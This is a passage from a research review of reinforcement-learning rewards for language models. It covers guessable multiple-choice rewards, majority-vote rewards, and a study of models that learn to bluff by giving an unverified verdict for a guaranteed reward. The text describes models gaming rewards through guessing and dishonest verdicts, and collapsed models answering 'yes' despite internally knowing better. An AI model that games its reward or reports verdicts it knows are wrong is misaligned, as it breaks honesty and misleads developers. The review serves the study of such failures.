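Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the way GRPO limits the size of each update reinforces what the model already tends to do, and Qwen tends to reason in the style of computer code, which helps in mathematics. Another is that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems. A third group of researchers calculated that the bias from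 limiting updates was too small to explain the gains, and found some gains in strong models from other families.

Experiments on guessable rewards are hard to interpret when they use Qwen models. If a Qwen model improves on MATH-500 after training on multiple-choice questions, the improvement doesn't show that the model learned anything from the rewards. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. A convincing experiment needs a comparison run with random rewards, a second family of models, or test problems written after the model's training data cutoff.

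### Training on multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Researchers can test whether guessable rewards matter by training a model on the same questions with and without their answer options. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B in *Nemotron-CrossThink*. About half of their 588,645 training questions were multiple choice, and the rest were open-ended. They also trained the model on a second version of the data, for which they removed the options from every multiple-choice question and discarded the questions that made no sense without them.

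| Training questions | Average of five general tests | Average of two mathematics tests | Average of all seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice and open-ended | 50.5% | 68.5% | 55.7% |
| Open-ended only | 51.3% | 70.8% | 56.9% |

Akter and colleagues suggest that removing the options helped because the model could no longer earn rewards by picking one at random. The result fits that explanation, but the gain of 1.2 points is small enough that repeating the training might change it. More than half of the gain comes from two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AMC23. Random rewards can also improve Qwen models' scores on MATH-500, and AMC23 is so short that one problem changes the score by 2.5 points.

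Another of their experiments got the same gain from simpler answers. They trained the model mostly on multiple-choice questions and asked it for either the letter alone or the letter and the option's text. The average was 54.5% with the letter alone and 53.3% with both. The program accepted only an exact match, so a model that chose the right option but reworded it got no reward. In this setup, false rejections seem to have mattered about as much as guessing.

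The multiple-choice format doesn't determine whether training works. When Akter and colleagues trained the model only on MMLU's multiple-choice training questions, its average score fell from 44.8% to 34.8%, and its AMC23 score fell from 40% to 5%. Training on multiple-choice questions written by language models raised the average slightly, to 45.7%.

If a language model grades open-ended questions, it may accept an answer that is too vague to be wrong. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) reports that after more than 500 rounds of training, a model answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some graders accepted it.

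*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) takes the opposite approach and turns open-ended tasks into two-option questions. For tasks such as writing, where no single answer is correct, the model sees a better and a worse response in random order and has to choose the better one. Random guessing earns the reward half the time, but preliminary experiments still showed a substantial improvement on open-ended tasks. A guessable reward can therefore be useful when no other check is available, though the model is trained to judge responses and has to transfer that skill to writing them.

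Developers can also keep the options and reduce the reward for guessing. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) describes models whose answers didn't match their reasoning after GRPO training on multiple-choice questions about images and videos. The paper proposes shuffling the options after the model answers, giving it its original reasoning, and asking it to answer again. If the two answers are inconsistent, the response receives a lower reward.

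This should catch a model whose reasoning supports one answer but which picks a letter out of habit. It won't catch a guess that appears in the reasoning, because a response that says the garden is "probably 5 metres wide" will still lead to 5 metres wherever that option is placed.

### Filtering the training questions

Developers can also remove questions before training starts. Akter and colleagues dropped open-ended questions whose reference answer was longer than ten words, because exact matching would reject too many correct responses. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, they also removed questions that the 7-billion-parameter version answered correctly on a single try. This raised the larger model's average from 65.8% to 68.0%.

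That filter selects for difficulty and does little about guessing. If the small model can't solve a four-option question and guesses, it will be right a quarter of the time, so the filter removes a quarter of such questions. The other three quarters stay in the training set, and the larger model can still guess their answers. As with the filter on the Ukrainian judges' examination, a question that passes shows only that one model got it wrong once.

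DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops any group in which all the responses earned the same reward. This saves computing time, since such groups have no effect on the model, but it favours guessable questions. If the model can't solve a question, the filter nearly always drops it when the answer is hard to guess, but keeps it 90% of the time when there are four options.

A more direct test for guessability is to ask the model for an answer several times, say eight, without letting it reason, and to discard the question if any answer is right. By the formula for repeated attempts, this removes most yes/no and four-option questions that the model guesses blindly, but hardly any with 1,000 equally likely answers. The test is almost a ban on multiple choice, but it also removes open-ended questions with predictable answers, such as small counts. It will discard some questions whose answers the model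 already knows, but training on those would add little.

### Rewards from a majority vote

When there is no answer key, a developer can use the model's most common answer instead. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) rewards each response that agrees with the majority of its group. Akter and colleagues similarly produced keys for some of their multiple-choice questions by taking the most common answer among several DeepSeek-R1 solutions.

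The rewards can be much more accurate than the majority answers. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one training run, the majority was right on 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority is wrong, most of the other wrong answers differ from it and correctly receive no reward.

That protection disappears when there are few possible answers. The table shows three hypothetical groups of eight responses in which the most common answer is wrong.

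| Type of question | Votes for the most common answer | Votes for the correct answer | Votes for other wrong answers | Correct rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole number up to 999 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 of 8 |
| Four options | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 of 8 |
| Yes/no | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 of 8 |

When the most common answer is wrong, a method that rewards agreement with the majority rewards that answer and rejects the correct one. On a yes/no question, every answer in the group is then scored wrongly, so the rewards are right only as often as the majority is. If the model guesses at random, the majority is right half the time and the model learns nothing.

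A model that is usually wrong will get worse, because training will mostly reward the wrong answer. If the model answers a yes/no question correctly 40% of the time, the majority answer from nine responses, which training rewards, will be right only 27% of the time.

Majority-vote rewards can work well on small sets of questions. They raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, whose answers have 1,000 possible values, from 12.9% to 40.2%. But in one comparison using larger training sets, every type of self-generated reward eventually made the model worse, even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward, which is all the developer would have seen, kept rising.

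Average accuracy can also hide damage. Across three models trained on self-generated rewards, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and 0.7% went the other way, while accuracy on a single try stayed level or rose. This can happen if the model becomes more consistent on some problems it could already solve and stops solving others that it had solved only occasionally.

A small number of trusted answers can prevent the collapse. In one study, correct labels for 20% of the problems were enough when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

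### When one verdict earns a reward without a check

Sometimes a program can check one of two verdicts but not the other. Suppose a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the function fails, the program can run the function on that input to confirm the bug. If it answers "correct", tests can't prove the answer right, because they may miss a bug.

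In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when such a reward teaches a model to bluff. In their experiments, the answer "correct" always earns *b*. The answer "buggy" must include an example input, and earns *r* if the function returns the wrong result on that input and nothing otherwise. One of their functions should return a given term of an arithmetic progression but subtracts 2 where it should subtract 1. Asked for the fifth term of a progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2, it returns 7 instead of 9, so answering "buggy" with that input earns *r*.

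Let *p* be the share of the model's attempts at such examples that work. On a buggy program, bluffing earns *b* for certain and an attempt earns *pr* on average. In a group of *n* responses that contains *j* bluffs, the average reward is (*jb* + (*n* − *j*)*pr*)/*n*. Subtracting it from each expected reward gives the advantages:

bluff: (*b* − *pr*)(*n* − *j*)/*n*

attempt: (*pr* − *b*)*j*/*n*

Whatever the mix of attempts and bluffs, attempts have a positive advantage when *pr*/*b* is above 1, and bluffs do when it is below 1. This is the examiners' break-even rule for penalties, except that training applies it to the model's average success.

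Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on small models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In the main task, a logic puzzle, the model had to say whether a statement followed from a list of facts and rules, such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2". To keep the reward like the one for code, they gave a reward of *b* for an unproved "yes". They gave *r* for a "no" only if the model also gave a complete and correct list of everything that does follow. The other tasks were finding bugs in Python functions and deciding whether to attempt school arithmetic problems.

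Honesty was how often the model gave the checkable verdict when that verdict was true. A run survived if honesty ended at 60% or more and collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. In the abstention task, "I don't know" is the answer with the guaranteed reward, so a collapse means the model gives up on problems it could attempt.

| Task and model | *p* before training | Highest *pr*/*b* at which all runs collapsed | Lowest *pr*/*b* at which all runs survived |
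| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic, two-level proofs, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same after extra training | 0.77 | No run collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.74 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.71 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

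No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 collapsed. The prediction is good for a formula with no fitted constants, but several limits in the table rest on a single run, and the ranges for code are wide. The experiments also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that including it would lower the threshold for the first task in the table to *r* = *b*, where *pr*/*b* is 0.77.

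### Why some runs recover: the random-pay control

Some runs below the threshold survived because the model got better at supplying evidence. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control in which the checkable verdict earned *r* at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. The expected reward was the same at the start, but the model could not raise it by improving.

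At a *pr*/*b* of 0.95 on the two-level puzzles, all four runs with the real check became less honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty. All four runs with random rewards fell to 1% or less. With the real check, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the current value of *pr*/*b* above 1. The recovery depends on timing, because the model can only improve at attempts while it still makes them.

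In all nine matched pairs below the threshold, the run with random rewards collapsed. Of the runs with the real check, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. A single run near the threshold can therefore survive or collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov built a model of this race and recorded its predictions for the three-level puzzle runs at 0.92 before those runs ended. The model predicted a 4% to 13% chance of survival for each run with the real check, and collapse under random rewards. None of the three runs with the real check survived, but they ended at 20% to 47% honesty, compared with almost zero under random rewards.

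This control also separates the effect of the check from whatever effect random rewards have on Qwen models. The puzzles were newly generated, so memorized test answers can't explain the difference either.

### Side effects on programs that are correct

The simple threshold leaves out the programs without bugs, on which "correct" is the right verdict. Training on them makes the model say "correct" more often, and this spills over to the buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term for this spillover, *κ*, so that honesty rises at a given step only if

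*pr*/*b* > 1 + *κ*

Here *p* is weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. As the model settles on the right verdict for the correct programs, the groups for those programs stop producing updates and *κ* shrinks.

Runs with a *pr*/*b* slightly above 1 therefore got worse before improving. At 1.25, the Qwen code model almost stopped reporting bugs and had recovered to only 39% after 100 steps. When the researchers trained it on buggy programs alone, it recognised 92% of them by step 10, but by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

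A large reward can cause the same mistake. At a *pr*/*b* of 2, both code models still recognised nearly four fifths of correct programs after 100 steps. At 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%, compared with 80% and 74% before training. The models caught more bugs with the larger reward, so a developer who looked only at the buggy programs would have thought it was better.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward and reducing it once the model's success rate has risen. On the three-level puzzles, they first gave the model extra training that rewarded only verdicts with valid evidence. They then reduced the reward to a level at which the untrained model would have had a *pr*/*b* of 0.92. In all three runs, the model stayed at least 67% honest. Models trained at this level from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest before partly recovering.

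The collapsed models could still tell the two cases apart, although they answered "yes" to nearly everything. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity on the two-level puzzles. When they applied it to ten collapsed models, it still ranked a true "yes" above a true "no" 92% to 99% of the time. A wrong verdict after this kind of training is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant information.

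### Rewards for abstaining and for stated confidence

Bottman and Oblomkov credit Kalai and colleagues (2025) with arguing that marking answers only as right or wrong rewards language models for guessing, and that a penalty for errors determines how confident a model should be before it answers, as in human exams.

For the abstention task in the table above, a correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer cost *λ*. Adding *λ* to all three payoffs changes no advantage and turns this into the earlier problem, with *b* = *λ* and *r* = 1 + *λ*. The threshold *pr*/*b* = 1 becomes

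*λ* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

or 2.34 for a model that starts with an accuracy of 70.1%. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with penalties on both sides of this value.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy at which answering breaks even | Problems on which the model abstained after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

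The model kept answering at a penalty of 2.93, just above the threshold, because its accuracy passed the break-even point of 75% within 40 steps. At a penalty of 9.38, it stopped answering nearly all problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

An ideal examinee would apply the break-even rule to each problem separately, but the trained model did so only slightly. At a penalty of 2.93, it abstained on 11% of the problems that it had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the others. With smaller penalties, it answered most of the problems on which its chance of being correct was below the break-even point. The penalty mainly changed how often the model abstained overall, much as the reward for "correct" changed its verdicts on every program.

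Bottman and Oblomkov review other experiments with similar results. Mohamadi and colleagues found that one penalty temporarily made a model abstain too often, and a harsher one made it abstain on everything. Song and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline mathematics problems that have no answer. Adding such problems to the training set, and rewarding refusal only on them, restored the behaviour.

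A reward can also ask the model how sure it is. Damani and colleagues, in the method known as RLCR, combine the reward for correctness with a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result. A model with a chance *p* of being right that states a confidence of *q* then earns on average

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals its true chance of being correct, *p*. The expected reward is then *p*². With *q* equal to *p*, a blind guess earns an average of 0.25 instead of 0.5 on a yes/no question, and about 0.06 instead of 0.25 on a four-option question.

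The Brier score may add little to the advantage of solving over guessing. If solving succeeds 60% of the time and the model always states 60% confidence, its average reward is 0.36, which is 0.11 more than for a blind yes/no guess. Without the Brier score, the lead is 0.10. If the model can tell which of its solutions worked, and states full confidence in those and none in the rest, its average reward rises to 0.60 and the lead to 0.35.
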